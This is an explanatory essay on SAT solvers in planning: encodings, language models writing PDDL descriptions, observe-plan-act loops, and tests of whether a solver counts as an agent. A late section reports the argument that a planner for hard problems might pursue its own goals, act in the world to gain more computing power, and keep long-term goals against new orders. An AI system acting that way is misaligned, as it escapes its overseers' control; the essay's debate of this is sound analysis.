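Two encoders can agree on all five decisions and still write formulas that take very different amounts of time to solve. Kautz and Selman's hand-made formulas of 1996 included general statements about blocks, such as that no block is on itself, only one block at a time can be directly on another, and the table is never on top of anything. These statements hold in every arrangement that legal moves can produce, so they don't rule out any plans. In *Automatic SAT-Compilation of Planning Problems*, Ernst, Millstein and Weld (1997) removed these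 statements from three of the formulas and ran Walksat five times on each version.

| Blocks-world formula | Statements about blocks | Variables | Clauses | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | included | 459 | 4,675 | 1 second |
| Smallest | removed | 534 | 3,060 | 4 seconds |
| Middle | included | 1,087 | 13,772 | 27 seconds |
| Middle | removed | 1,235 | 7,457 | 72 seconds |
| Largest | included | 3,016 | 50,457 | 380 seconds |
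| Largest | removed | 3,526 | 22,535 | more than 7,000 seconds |

The longer formulas were faster to solve. For the largest problem, the statements about blocks more than doubled the number of clauses and made Walksat at least 18 times as fast on average, although individual runs varied a lot. Part of the speed that Kautz and Selman reported in 1996 therefore came from what they knew about blocks.

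Ernst and colleagues also built Medic, a planner whose compiler writes the formula from a start, a goal and a list of actions. The compiler can encode each problem in eight ways, combining four ways of representing actions with two kinds of frame axioms. It can give every action its own variable, or split each action into parts, as Kautz and colleagues split a move into the block, its source and its destination. Different types of action can then have separate variables or share them. The compiler can also number the actions and write the number in binary, so 13 variables per step are enough for the 8,000 possible moves of 20 blocks.

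Numbering the actions in binary did badly, though it seems the most compact choice. Before solving a formula, Medic simplifies it by working out whatever values it can. Each binary variable helps to describe every action, so the simplifier could work out very little. Binary numbering produced one of the two worst encodings when combined with frame axioms that list everything an action leaves unchanged.

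One of the two smallest encodings gave every action its own variable and used frame axioms that list what could have changed each fact. Kautz and Selman had dismissed it as impractical. The parcel formula uses the same encoding, except that Medic also lets actions share a step if they don't conflict. The two smallest encodings were also quick to solve, but Ernst and colleagues warn that their Walksat settings may have favoured some encodings over others.

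The compiler saves space by leaving out irrelevant details. For example, moving a block off block B leaves B clear, whichever block moves and wherever it goes. With split actions, one clause can state this for every block and destination, replacing up to 400 clauses if there are 20 blocks. Such methods could halve the number of variables and shrink the formula by 80%. Medic's best formula was never more than about twice the size of the hand-made formula without its statements about blocks.

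Encodings also differ in how fast they grow with the length of the plan. Mali and Kambhampati (1999), in *On the utility of Plan-space (Causal) Encodings*, compared formulas that describe the situation at every time, like the parcel formula, with causal encodings. A causal encoding records which earlier step makes each precondition true and checks that no step in between undoes it. Doubling the number of steps roughly doubles the number of clauses in a formula that describes every time. The number can grow fourfold in the best causal encoding they found, and eightfold in the one published earlier. Larger encodings were generally harder to solve in their experiments. But extra clauses can also make a formula easier to solve, as the statements about blocks do, by helping the solver reject impossible arrangements early.

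Compilers like Medic's automated one part of the encoder's work, turning a description into clauses, but a person still had to write the description. Medic's compiler also had no general method for generating the statements about blocks, and Ernst and colleagues suggested further research into deducing some of them automatically.

### When people have to judge success

"Parcel in B" is an easy test to write, but many goals depend on somebody's judgement. Aaronson's post *The NP genie* covers such goals, because the genie's answers only have to convince competent people who look at the evidence. His questions for it included where to find Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, intact dinosaur DNA and the Ark of the Covenant. A reader, Ernest Davis, asked how anyone who dug up the Ark could verify that it was the Ark. Aaronson later required anyone proposing a question to explain how people would verify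 the answer, if that wasn't obvious.

Stephens-Davidowitz objects that a plan can sound good to people and still fail. This is a bigger problem for a powerful search than for a person with a few ideas. Suppose there are a million possible plans, of which 100 would work. Reviewers approve all 100 but also wrongly approve 1% of the others, which is about 10,000 plans. If a solver returns an arbitrary approved plan, it will work only about 1% of the time, even though the reviewers judge 99% of plans correctly.

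Stephens-Davidowitz suggested two partial remedies. If people could score how good a plan seems, the user could search for a plan with nearly the highest score. But the highest score may go to the plan that is best at impressing people. The user could also ask whether any argument would convince people that the plan is a really bad idea. This would expose many bad plans, but people can misjudge arguments, and a good plan may also have a convincing argument against it. He then considered asking for a fusion power plant with stated efficiency and safety requirements, but thought people would still be poor at checking the design.

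Other readers asked for things that depend on people's reactions. One wanted a very funny joke. Another, Drake Thomas, wanted to know what text of at most 1,000 characters would convince a particular person to do a particular thing. If people laugh at the joke or act on the text, the genie has done what the user asked. Human judgement is a good test when the goal is to produce that judgement, but a less reliable one for other goals, such as a cooler climate.

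A solver can't consult people during its search, so the encoder also has to turn their judgement into clauses. One way would be to train a model to predict what people would approve and then encode the model. The solver would then look for plans that the model predicts people would approve, including plans for which that prediction is wrong.

### Can language models write the description?

Most planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A PDDL description has two files. The domain file defines the kinds of facts, the possible actions, and what those actions require and cause. The problem file lists the objects, the start and the goal. A planner can usually choose the horizon itself, so the two files contain most of what an encoder has to decide.

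In 2023 Liu and colleagues introduced LLM+P, a system in which a language model wrote the problem file and a planner then found the plan. A person had to supply the domain file and an example description paired with its problem file. More recent studies have tested newer models, and some have given the models more of the encoder's work. Many of these studies used heuristic-search planners, but a SAT planner can start from the same kind of description.

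A resulting file is syntactically valid if a program can read it, and faithful if it describes the actual situation and goal. The parcel formula is valid whether or not there is a vase, but it is not faithful if there is one.

**Writing only the goal.** For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from employees of a video game testing company. More than half of the goals came from people who had never written PDDL and had not seen the domain files. The domain file could express 45 of the goals, and the model was supposed to explain why the other 45 could not be expressed. Such an explanation would be the right response to "don't break the vase" if the domain file had no facts about vases.

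Six models from 2025 gave correct answers for 92% to 96% of the goals, and only one of their 540 answers contained invalid syntax. The most common error, made 18 times in 270 chances, was to write a goal for a request that the domain file could not express. A planner could accept such a goal and solve a different problem from the one the tester had in mind. The error was more common before Balyo and colleagues expanded the instructions with examples of why a goal might be impossible to express. In their application, software can read the starting state directly from the game, but they write that the domain file still requires experts.

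In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had models write a problem file from a domain file and a written description of the problem. The models had up to three attempts. After a failed attempt, they received feedback from programs that checked the file and searched for a plan, and from a language model acting as a critic. The researchers then compared the final files with reference files that the models had not seen.

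The table shows results for models that received no worked example. The classical problems come from Planetarium, a set of test problems for this task. The other problems also involve time or quantities such as fuel. Each run covered up to 60 problems. An exact match may use different names for the objects but must otherwise contain the same facts, goal and quantity to optimise. For the classical problems, a further test checked whether differently written files had the same meaning.

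| Problems | Model | Readable file | Plan found | Exact match | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | gpt-4.1-mini | 100% | 65% | 20% | 27% |
| Classical | gpt-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 93% |
| Classical | opus-4.7 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 100% |
| Time or quantities | gpt-4.1-mini | 100% | 55% | 0% | not tested |
| Time or quantities | gpt-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Time or quantities | opus-4.7 | 95% | 97% | 25% | not tested |

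On the classical problems, the oldest model always wrote readable files, but only about a quarter of them had the right meaning. The newer models made few errors of this kind. The low figures for problems with time or quantities are harder to interpret, because a file can differ from the reference and still be correct. However, Rosa and colleagues found errors that included missing starting quantities and missing or wrong statements of what to minimise. Without such a statement, a planner may return a plan that reaches the goal but wastes fuel.

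Another common error was an incomplete or inaccurate starting state. One group of Planetarium problems resembles the parcel problem, but with balls instead of parcels and a robot that has grippers. Without an example, gpt-4.1-mini failed at least one check on every problem in this group. The critic most often flagged facts about where the balls were, which ones the robot was carrying and which grippers were free.

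The critic was unreliable. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 files by hand and judged 17 of them faithful. The critic accepted nine of the 17 faithful files and three of the seven unfaithful ones. It was therefore right in 13 of 24 cases, while a critic that accepted everything would have been right in 17. On one set of problems, the share of gpt-4.1-mini's files that matched the reference fell from 67% before the repairs to 57% after them.

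In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) had language models write both files of the description. The models received a short text that named the possible actions and listed the objects, the start and the goal. They also received the names of each action's parameters, but had to work out what the actions required and caused. The system could write and edit files, check their syntax, run a planner and ask another language model whether the resulting plan made sense. The checking model saw the original text and the plan, but not the files.

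Laule and colleagues built a set of 711 problems in 23 domains and set aside four domains, with 106 problems, for the test. The plans ranged from 2 to 557 steps. A simulator ran each plan, which passed only if every action was possible and the goal held at the end. PDDLCoder's plans passed on 95 of the 106 problems. Language models that wrote plans directly passed on at most 79, and adapted versions of earlier methods for writing PDDL passed on at most 48.

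One of the four test domains was new. In it, a robot arm has to move coloured rings to pegs of the same colour, and a peg can hold several rings. The text doesn't mention that the arm can't pull out a ring from underneath another. Language models often produced plans that included this move, the same kind of mistake as forgetting the vase. The model that reviewed the plans could detect the problem and prompt the main model to correct the files. A critic with some general knowledge of objects can therefore find rules that nobody wrote down, although the critic in the study by Rosa and colleagues made many mistakes.

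### Errors that a planner can and can't reveal

A planner reveals some errors by failing to find a plan. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists missing objects, inconsistent use of predicates (the names for types of facts) and incomplete starting facts as typical errors that can make a problem invalid or unsolvable, and argues that checking and solving the files reliably exposes these failures. This works for facts the plan needs. If the problem file omits the fact that the parcel is in A, the planner treats it as false and finds no plan. But if the file omits the vase, the planner still finds a plan, so the omission goes undetected.

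The balance between the two kinds of error depends on the model and the task. In *AlgoPilot* (2026), GLM-5 solved between 47% and 55% of the planning tasks, and Qwen3-Coder solved fewer than 8%. Qwen3-Coder often wrote a Python program when it should have written PDDL. Neither model had a failure in which the planner found a valid plan for the wrong problem. Both models' failures were easy to detect. In contrast, most of the files that gpt-5.5 wrote for problems with time or quantities caused no problems in the planner but still differed from the reference.

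A more direct test of faithfulness is to try the plan under a trusted description. *SPAR* (2025) did this for domain files about drones, because a plan that works under the rules a model wrote may be impossible under the correct ones. The simulator in the PDDLCoder study served the same purpose. But both tests require someone to have already written the correct rules, and a user who needs a language model to write the description usually doesn't have them.

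### How small is the addition?

For problems described in words, PDDLCoder comes close to the short program that would support the claim about a small addition. No expert has to write PDDL for a new task, and most of the plans work.

But the short program calls a language model, which supplies the knowledge about rings, pegs and robot arms. Each new task takes little work, but the addition as a whole is very large because it includes a model trained on an enormous amount of text.

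Some language models can also do without the solver. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared models that answered directly with a system in which the same models wrote PDDL for a planner. On four sets of planning problems, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 28% by itself and 98% with the planner, while Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% either way. The planner therefore supplied most of the ability in the GPT-5.4 system but almost none in the Gemini-3-flash system. Writing PDDL didn't clearly help either model schedule meetings or trips. La Malfa and colleagues used another language model to judge whether the plans were right, and they warn that such judges are brittle.

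Language models also make mistakes when they plan without a solver. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, gave four language models 50 tasks, ten of which were impossible. The best combination of model and method solved 78% of the possible tasks when it had to submit a complete plan. When the models acted one step at a time, none solved more than 40%. They recognised impossible tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts. A solver can prove that a formula has no solution, but this shows that the task is impossible only if the formula describes the task faithfully. If the formula included the vase in the goal but no action for moving it, the solver would correctly report that the formula has no solution, and the user would wrongly conclude that the task was impossible.

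Language models can even help to write solvers. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had a coding agent build an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving with rules for things like equality. They wrote none of the solver's code, but they gave the agent instructions, test methods and, in one case, an example proof. The agent also used an existing solver, CaDiCaL, for the SAT part. The new solver solved 7,468 of the test problems, while the established solver z3 solved 7,500. If a language model can supply both the description and much of the code for a solver, we could equally call the solver a small addition to the language model.

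Most of these experiments also began with a text prepared for the task. Many of the descriptions in the study by Rosa and colleagues came from templates that turned the reference files into sentences, so they mentioned every object and starting fact. A robot in a real building gets no such text. It might have to write the description from camera images, and *Simulation to Rules* (2025) notes that models which process images tend to miscount rows and columns or misjudge distances. If someone only tells the robot to take the parcel to room B, the language model can't include the vase unless it gets that information from another source.

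## What has to be added to a solver to make an agent?

Even a faithful description of the two rooms goes out of date when something unexpected happens. To cope with that, a system has to notice the change, write a new formula and act on the new answer. The encoding loop does this by repeating six steps:

1. Observe the world.
2. Update the description, which covers both the facts that hold now and the rules for what each action requires and causes.
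3. Choose a goal and a horizon.
4. Write the formula.
5. Run the solver.
6. If the solver finds a plan, carry out some or all of it. If not, decide what to do instead. Then go back to step 1.

The solver does only step 5, and a short program can do step 4. The other steps need sensors, motors and a source of goals, which could be a person, a list of orders or another program.

Testing one horizon after another also repeats steps 4 and 5, but it takes in no new observations, so every formula describes the same starting moment.

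### Two earlier designs

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence describes a simple problem-solving agent with almost the same parts. It updates its picture of the world, chooses a goal, describes the problem and searches for a sequence of actions. A SAT solver could do the search. But the agent puts the actions in a queue and computes new ones only when the queue is empty, as the lecture note *Problem-solving agents* from the National University of Singapore explains. The note includes a question for students about what this means when actions have unexpected results.

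*Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues, 2014) divides a KGP (knowledge, goals and plan) agent into many more parts. Planning is one of its seven reasoning capabilities. The others are reacting to changes, deciding on goals, identifying what an action requires, identifying what it causes, reasoning about time and solving constraints. The agent can also sense and act. Eight kinds of transition change its state, and only one uses planning.

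A separate component called a cycle theory determines which transition comes next. According to Kakas and colleagues, most designs follow a fixed order of observing, planning and acting. A cycle theory can produce that order, but it also lets the agent revise its goals before planning, or check that an action is possible before attempting it.

One example is a travelling businessman's handheld device that has to buy a plane ticket from Madrid to Denver. The device plans to buy it online, but has no information on whether it will have an internet connection or whether anyone sells tickets to Denver online. It adds two checks to the plan and buys the ticket only if both succeed.

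A SAT solver can't make such checks by itself. It would assume what it needs and set "tickets to Denver are on sale online" to true, as with the parcel in one of two lockers. The programming notebook *classical planning approaches* also warns about this problem. But the satisfying assignment records the assumption, so the loop can read it and check it before the robot or the device relies on it.

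### The parcel slips

Suppose the robot picks up the parcel at step 1 but then loses its grip, and the parcel lands back on the floor of room A. The old plan has the robot move to B at step 2 and drop the parcel there at step 3. It can still move, but it will have nothing to drop. How long the delay lasts depends on when the loop detects the dropped parcel.

| When the loop checks | What it finds | New plan | Parcel in B at |
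|---|---|---|---|
| After every action | time 1: robot and parcel both in A | pick up, move to B, drop | time 4 |
| Before every action, but only that action's preconditions | time 2: robot in B, parcel in A | move to A, pick up, move to B, drop | time 6 |
| When the plan has run out | time 3: robot in B, parcel in A | the same four actions | time 7 |

The problem-solving agent with the queue behaves as in the last row. An agent like the one Kakas and colleagues describe could do better, because it could detect the slip at time 1 by checking the effects of the pick-up, or at time 2 by checking the preconditions of the drop.

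Frequent checks don't require frequent use of the solver. A satisfying assignment includes a predicted value for every fact in the formula at each time, such as "parcel held at time 1". The loop can compare the four predicted facts with the four observed ones and write a new formula for the solver only if they differ. This comparison detects only changes in facts that have variables, so a robot whose formula leaves out the vase would carry on after breaking it.

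In the first row of the table, the robot and the parcel are back where they started. The new three-step formula therefore has the same 134 clauses as the old one, and a solver with the same settings returns the same plan. If the gripper is faulty, this could repeat forever, because the solver keeps no record of earlier formulas. Another part of the loop has to count the failures and change the description, for example by removing the pick-up action or adding one for fetching help.

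Suppose a van leaves room B at time 3 and the parcel must be there by then. After the slip only two steps remain, and the two-step formula has no solution. The solver returns that result and stops. The loop could move the deadline to time 4, give up, or choose another goal, such as having the robot in B at time 3 with the parcel still in its gripper, which takes only a pick-up and a move. The right choice depends on whether the van will wait or the driver will take a parcel from a robot, and the formula contains neither fact. If the program adds a step whenever a formula has no solution, its programmer has decided that a late delivery is better than none.

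A badly chosen horizon can stop the robot even when nothing goes wrong. With a horizon of 4, one of the five solutions begins with an idle step. Suppose the loop carries out only the first step of each plan, then calls the solver again with the same horizon. If the solver always returns that solution, the robot never moves, although every plan is correct. A fixed deadline prevents this because the horizon shrinks to 3 after the idle step, and the only three-step plan begins with the pick-up.

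### Blocking the door

The parcel robot now looks like an agent, but a recording of three motor commands would also deliver the parcel if nothing went wrong, so we need a test that tells the two apart. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers one by defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or way of choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set another price if it learned that customers reacted differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider.

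Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. Moving the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9 swaps these two probabilities, as does changing the ice so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time. The mouse passes the test if it can learn about the change from repeated trials and switches to the left.

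The experiment can also distinguish goals from means. If getting the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up, the mouse would stop adjusting to changes in the ice. It therefore cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues don't count an existing thermostat as an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone replaced the heater with a device that cools the room. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error with rewards, the same way. The training process can adapt to a different environment, but the finished policy is frozen and generally can't.

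Kenton and colleagues' definition is easy to apply to a SAT solver, though they don't discuss one. Suppose a closed door now separates the two rooms, so that the command to move to B no longer gets the robot there. If nobody changes the formula, the solver returns the same three actions as before, so, like the thermostat, it doesn't adapt.

If the encoder then observes the door, it adds the fact "door open" to the description and makes this a precondition of both moves. With the door closed, the formula has no solution at any horizon. If the description also lists an action for opening the door, the shortest plan has four steps. The solver's program is the same in all these cases, and the answer changes only because the encoder observes the door. By this test, the agent is the encoder, the solver and the rest of the loop together.

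One could object that the test was unfair to the solver, because Kenton and colleagues expect a system to adapt only if it is aware of the change, and they note that people are easy to inform in ordinary language. If describing the door in the formula counts as informing the solver, then the solver does adapt. But a person who hears about the door already has a goal and keeps it, while the solver gets its goal in the same file as the information about the door and keeps neither after it answers. One could still call the solver an agent for the length of one run, but then a route finder that only displays its result would also be an agent whenever someone used it.

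If we include the creation process, as with the thermostat, a solver together with its developers may be an agent that aims at winning competitions, but not one that aims at delivering parcels. The developers would change the solver if competitions rewarded something other than fast and correct answers. They have no reason to change it because of a closed door, since the encoder handles doors.

The loop can also fail the test. Suppose someone swaps two wires, so that the command for moving to B now moves the robot to A, and vice versa. The robot is in A with the parcel, sends the command for moving to B and stays where it is. If the loop updates only the facts, it registers that the robot is still in A, applies the old rules and sends the same command again, so it handles this change no better than the thermostat. A loop that also updates its rules, and sometimes tries an action to see what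 happens, could discover that the command for moving to A now leads to B. So a loop may be an agent with regard to closed doors but not swapped wires, depending on how much of the description it can revise.

A changed plan is not always evidence of adaptation. The proofs in *Discovering Agents* assume that an agent picks among equally good options in a fixed order, but a solver may switch from one solution to another merely because someone has renumbered the variables. So the experimenter has to look for changes that the goal explains, such as opening the door first.

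### Explaining the robot by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asks instead whether it is useful to predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He calls this the intentional stance. Someone who assumes that the robot wants the parcel in B and believes the door is open can predict its next move without reading its code.

The intentional stance works for the solver too. Nobody can follow millions of guesses in their head, but assuming that the solver wants to satisfy the formula correctly predicts its answer if the formula has only one solution and the solver has enough time. Dennett's criterion therefore rates the solver as more like an agent than the door test does. But the prediction relies only on a desire about the formula, and adding a desire about parcels wouldn't help predict anything else.

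Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. An observer describes a system both as a device that maps inputs to outputs and as an agent that pursues a goal. If the two kinds are equally likely to begin with, the probability that the system is an agent is A / (A + D), where A is the probability of its behaviour under the agent descriptions and D is the probability under the device descriptions.

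The test used a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device was a table with one action for each combination of the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. With 24 combinations and four directions to choose from, there are 4²⁴ such tables, or about 280 trillion. An agent headed for one of the balloons and made occasional mistakes.

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent descriptions made its path about 940 times as probable as the device descriptions did. The agent descriptions also did better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. When it ran in circles or turned at every wall, a few simple reactions explained its path better than any goal. On another path, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned to another. An observer who allowed for changes of goal classified it as an agent,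 but one who didn't would have classified it as a device.

A robot that receives a new goal clause every few minutes would present the same difficulty. An observer who doesn't expect new orders may see it as wandering, while the person sending the orders sees it pursue each goal efficiently.

A system can count as an agent without planning. Orseau and colleagues mention AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the Go program that chooses a move from the current position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of numbers, but the goal "win at Go" is very short. They count the thermostat as a borderline case because its mechanism, "heat when it is too cold", and its goal, "keep the room near the set temperature", are about equally simple to describe.

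Kenton and colleagues criticise this method because it relies only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly could therefore pass for an agent. They add that a single yes-or-no choice provides little evidence under this method, because the description of the choice is already so short that a goal can't shorten it.

The recording of three motor commands illustrates the first criticism. If nothing goes wrong, the recording and the loop produce the same movements, so the calculation gives both the same probability of being an agent. If the parcel slips, the recording sends the robot on to B with an empty gripper, while the loop sends it back for the parcel. An observer who watched many deliveries, including some with accidents, could also tell the two apart by behaviour alone. The two methods therefore disagree most when the observer has seen little of the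 system's behaviour. Interfering with the system, as Kenton and colleagues suggest, is a quick way to see more.

### Where does the agent end?

Before applying any of these tests, we have to choose which system to test. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this choice, and several others, can change the result. It starts from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. It then argues that each of these properties depends on a choice by the observer, and calls the set of choices a reference frame.

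Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick shows the difficulty of drawing an agent's boundary, since the stick may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The source of an action can also be hard to identify. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over doesn't seem to act, but the result of a formal test depends on which causes the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method.

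Goals are even easier to find. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees seems to have the goal of 20 degrees, so we need a way to decide which goals are meaningful. Similarly, a fixed rule that chooses an action for each situation is adaptive only if a change in output counts as adapting even when the rule stays the same. A solver is such a rule, with formulas as the situations and answers as the actions.

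For the parcel problem, there are at least four places to draw the boundary.

| Boundary around | Outputs | What it might be said to pursue | Does it respond to a closed door? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver | true and false values | a satisfying assignment | no |
| The solver and the encoder, used once | a plan | the goal clause | only if the door closes before the encoder looks |
| The whole loop, with sensors and motors | movements of the robot | the goals it chooses or receives in step 3 | yes, if it observes the door |
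| The loop and the person who ordered the parcel | anything the person can do | whatever the person needs the parcel for | yes, for example by phoning someone with a key |

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but some answers in the last column are still better than others. Once we have drawn the boundary, opening and closing the door gives a definite result, just as a train has a definite speed relative to the platform. The claim that a universal solver is a latent agent is about the solver, so the boundary belongs around the solver. Somebody who defends the claim by pointing to the robot's flexible behaviour has switched to the boundary in the third row. Abel and colleagues leave open which rules for choosing a frame are defensible, although they suggest preferring frames that predict or explain more. By that standard, the whole loop is the better frame for someone who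 wants to know whether the parcel will arrive.

Other definitions of an agent set different requirements. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the definition by Kenton and colleagues, which it calls functional because it concerns what a system does and not whether it has experiences. *Active Inference* (2026) requires more than this, since actions must also be intentional, rational and explainable, meaning that beliefs and desires cause them.

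The loop arguably meets even this requirement. Its rules and observed facts serve as beliefs, its goal clause serves as a desire, and together they produce the robot's movements. Kakas and colleagues likewise describe their agent's stored knowledge as beliefs, its goals as desires and its plans as intentions. But philosophers disagree about whether sentences stored in a computer can be beliefs, and the parcel problem doesn't settle that question.

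### Is the formula the solver's world?

People who think the solver itself is an agent can point to its inner loop of guessing and learning. If we treat the formula as its world, guesses are its actions, contradictions are its observations, and learned clauses are its memory.

Some solvers fit this description closely. *SC-Square* (2022) describes how MapleSAT treats choosing the next variable as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to learn which of several slot machines pays best. Each variable corresponds to a slot machine, and its reward depends on how often it helps to produce learned clauses. This method won MapleSAT a victory in the annual SAT competition.

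Newer research uses the same vocabulary. *SAT-ACT* (2026) trains a solver to choose variables using "action preferences" derived from the outcomes of different choices. *Learning from Algorithm Feedback* (2025), which also trains a system to guide solvers, defines reinforcement learning as an agent learning from an environment by trial and error.

MapleSAT even seems to pass the test that the solver failed with the door. If different variables produced the learned clauses, MapleSAT would come to choose different variables. It is older and simpler than a neural network that is trained in advance and then frozen, but it is more agent-like in this respect, because the network can't revise its rule for choosing variables during a run.

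But this world contains no parcels, only variables, which the solver chooses for their effects on the search. Those effects are the same whether variable 17 stands for a delivery or an exam. A guess also differs from an action because the solver can undo it without affecting anyone outside. *Problem Solving as Search*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, explains that an agent can search its model for a sequence of actions before acting in the world. In the parcel problem, the solver made two wrong guesses about where things would be, and the robot didn't move. If the robot had made the same mistakes in the room, it would have had to undo them there.

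The inner loop therefore gives some support to the claim that a solver is an agent in a world of clauses, but none to the claim that it has goals for anything the clauses describe. Each guess does change the physical world a little, since computer memory is part of it. However, MapleSAT's reward depends only on which clauses it learns, and it would learn the same ones on any computer that ran it correctly.

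The separation is less complete when a solver learns from its own running time. Some choices of variable may be faster because the data they need is already in the processor's fastest memory. A solver trained to reduce its running time could learn to favour these choices, and its behaviour would then depend on a fact about the machine that is not encoded in any clause. It could still act only by choosing the next variable. Whether such a program is an agent in the ordinary sense, or only in an extended one, is a matter of definition. How much it can affect outside the formula depends on which choices its designers give it.

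### Does hard planning need an agent?

Some people who worry about advanced AI argue that a planner for very hard problems must already be an agent. Suppose someone wants a plan for making a battery that nobody knows how to build. The planner would have to decide which papers to read, which part of the problem to tackle first and when to abandon an approach. It would base these decisions on what helped it make progress, so it would pursue goals of its own long before anyone carried out the plan. They worry that it might go beyond reading papers and act in the world to get more computing power, which would also help it finish the plan.

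The claim can only be true of planning that finishes in a reasonable time. Without a time limit, a program can find any plan within the horizon by trying every sequence of actions in alphabetical order, and nothing about that program resembles an agent.

Some formulas can also be solved quickly without anything like trial and error. If no clause has more than two entries, a program can follow the chains of forced values and decide whether the formula can be satisfied in time proportional to its length. Nobody knows a method that is fast for all formulas, but nothing in complexity theory implies that fast methods for the cases people care about must resemble an agent.

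Some evidence does support the claim. With Rintanen's planning rules, a SAT solver works back from the goal through a series of subgoals, which is part of what people mean by agent-like search. But these subgoals are variables in the formula, and the solver doesn't use them after the run ends.

A more important difference between the battery and the parcel than difficulty is that nobody can write the battery's formula yet, because nobody knows the rules that its clauses would have to state. Someone has to run experiments, revise the description and decide what to try next, which are steps 1, 2, 3 and 6 of the encoding loop. If inventing the battery needs an agent, the loop can be that agent, and a better solver would make it more effective. The argument would then be a reason to worry about loops with access to laboratories and money, but it wouldn't show that the program in step 5 had acquired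 goals.

Supporters of the claim may reply that the steps can't be kept separate for long. On this view, a mind that does good research searches, notices what it doesn't know and goes to find out, perhaps thousands of times a day, rather than handing a finished description to a separate search program. If a system must combine all these steps to invent new things, we can learn little about the most capable planners from the parcel problem, where the steps divide cleanly.

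Even then, being able to pursue any goal is different from pursuing the same goal in every situation. A system could be very good at planning batteries on Monday and parcels on Tuesday without pursuing either on Wednesday. People who expect trouble answer that long projects favor systems that keep their goals. If each morning's orders replaced the goal of a forty-day project, the robot would never finish it, so its builders would want the loop to keep that goal. Others answer that a loop can keep a goal for forty days and still give it up when told to. A solver that starts each formula with an empty memory keeps no goal between formulas, so the dispute is about what the loop stores from one cycle to the next and who may change it.

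## What do solvers already working in control loops show?

Engineers have built loops of observing, planning and acting since the 1960s, so we can look up what each loop stored and who could change it. Like SAT solvers, the planners in the systems below searched a description that came from outside the planner, though they were not SAT solvers themselves. One spacecraft also carried a diagnosis program whose descriptions were propositional formulas, the kind that SAT solvers handle.

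### A theorem prover and a robot without arms

*Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) describes making plans with QA3, a program that searches for proofs. QA3 used first-order logic, which is more expressive than SAT because it can make statements about all objects or all situations at once. The user wrote the facts and the effects of actions as axioms, and the goal as a theorem to prove.

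In Green's first example, an object is at point b, and the axioms state that a robot can push it from b to c and from c to d. The user asks QA3 to prove that a situation exists in which the object is at d. The proof has to produce such a situation, which QA3 describes by the actions that lead to it, as "push from c to d, in the situation after pushing from b to c". To carry out this plan, the robot starts with the inner action, the push from b to c.

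QA3 needs more axioms to plan with actions whose results are uncertain. Suppose action i takes a machine from position a to either b or c, and nobody knows which. From b, action j leads to the goal, and from c, action k does. QA3 can prove that the machine can reach the goal, but its answer is "i then j, or i then k", which gives the machine no way to choose between j and k. If the user adds axioms for testing the machine's position, the answer can become "do i, then do j if at b, otherwise k". A plan can therefore include an observation only if the user has described how to make it.

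Green worked at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had a robot that moved boxes by pushing them with its bumper. The boxes slipped, the floor was uneven, and the axioms didn't specify how the weight in each box was distributed. Green therefore thought the robot needed a loop in which it planned a push, carried it out, backed up, looked at the box, and planned again if the box was in the wrong place. If the robot hit an unknown obstacle, it would add the obstacle to its model before planning again.

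The loop also made the prover's work easier. One of Green's axioms was that everything the robot doesn't push stays where it is, which is false if one box knocks into another. But the robot would see the result after the push, so Green could use simpler, less accurate axioms. These can lead to shorter proofs.

Green considered putting the whole loop into logic, so that the prover would reason about feedback and call itself. He had already written axioms for the prover's own search strategy and noted that the program might then be able to modify that strategy. Such problems were well beyond what QA3 could solve, and he did not try to formalise the loop.

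Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, lists two disadvantages of Green's approach that caused difficulties even with ordinary plans. After every action, the prover had to prove again that all the irrelevant facts were unchanged. Its efficiency also depended heavily on how the user expressed the problem, as the speed of SAT planners later did.

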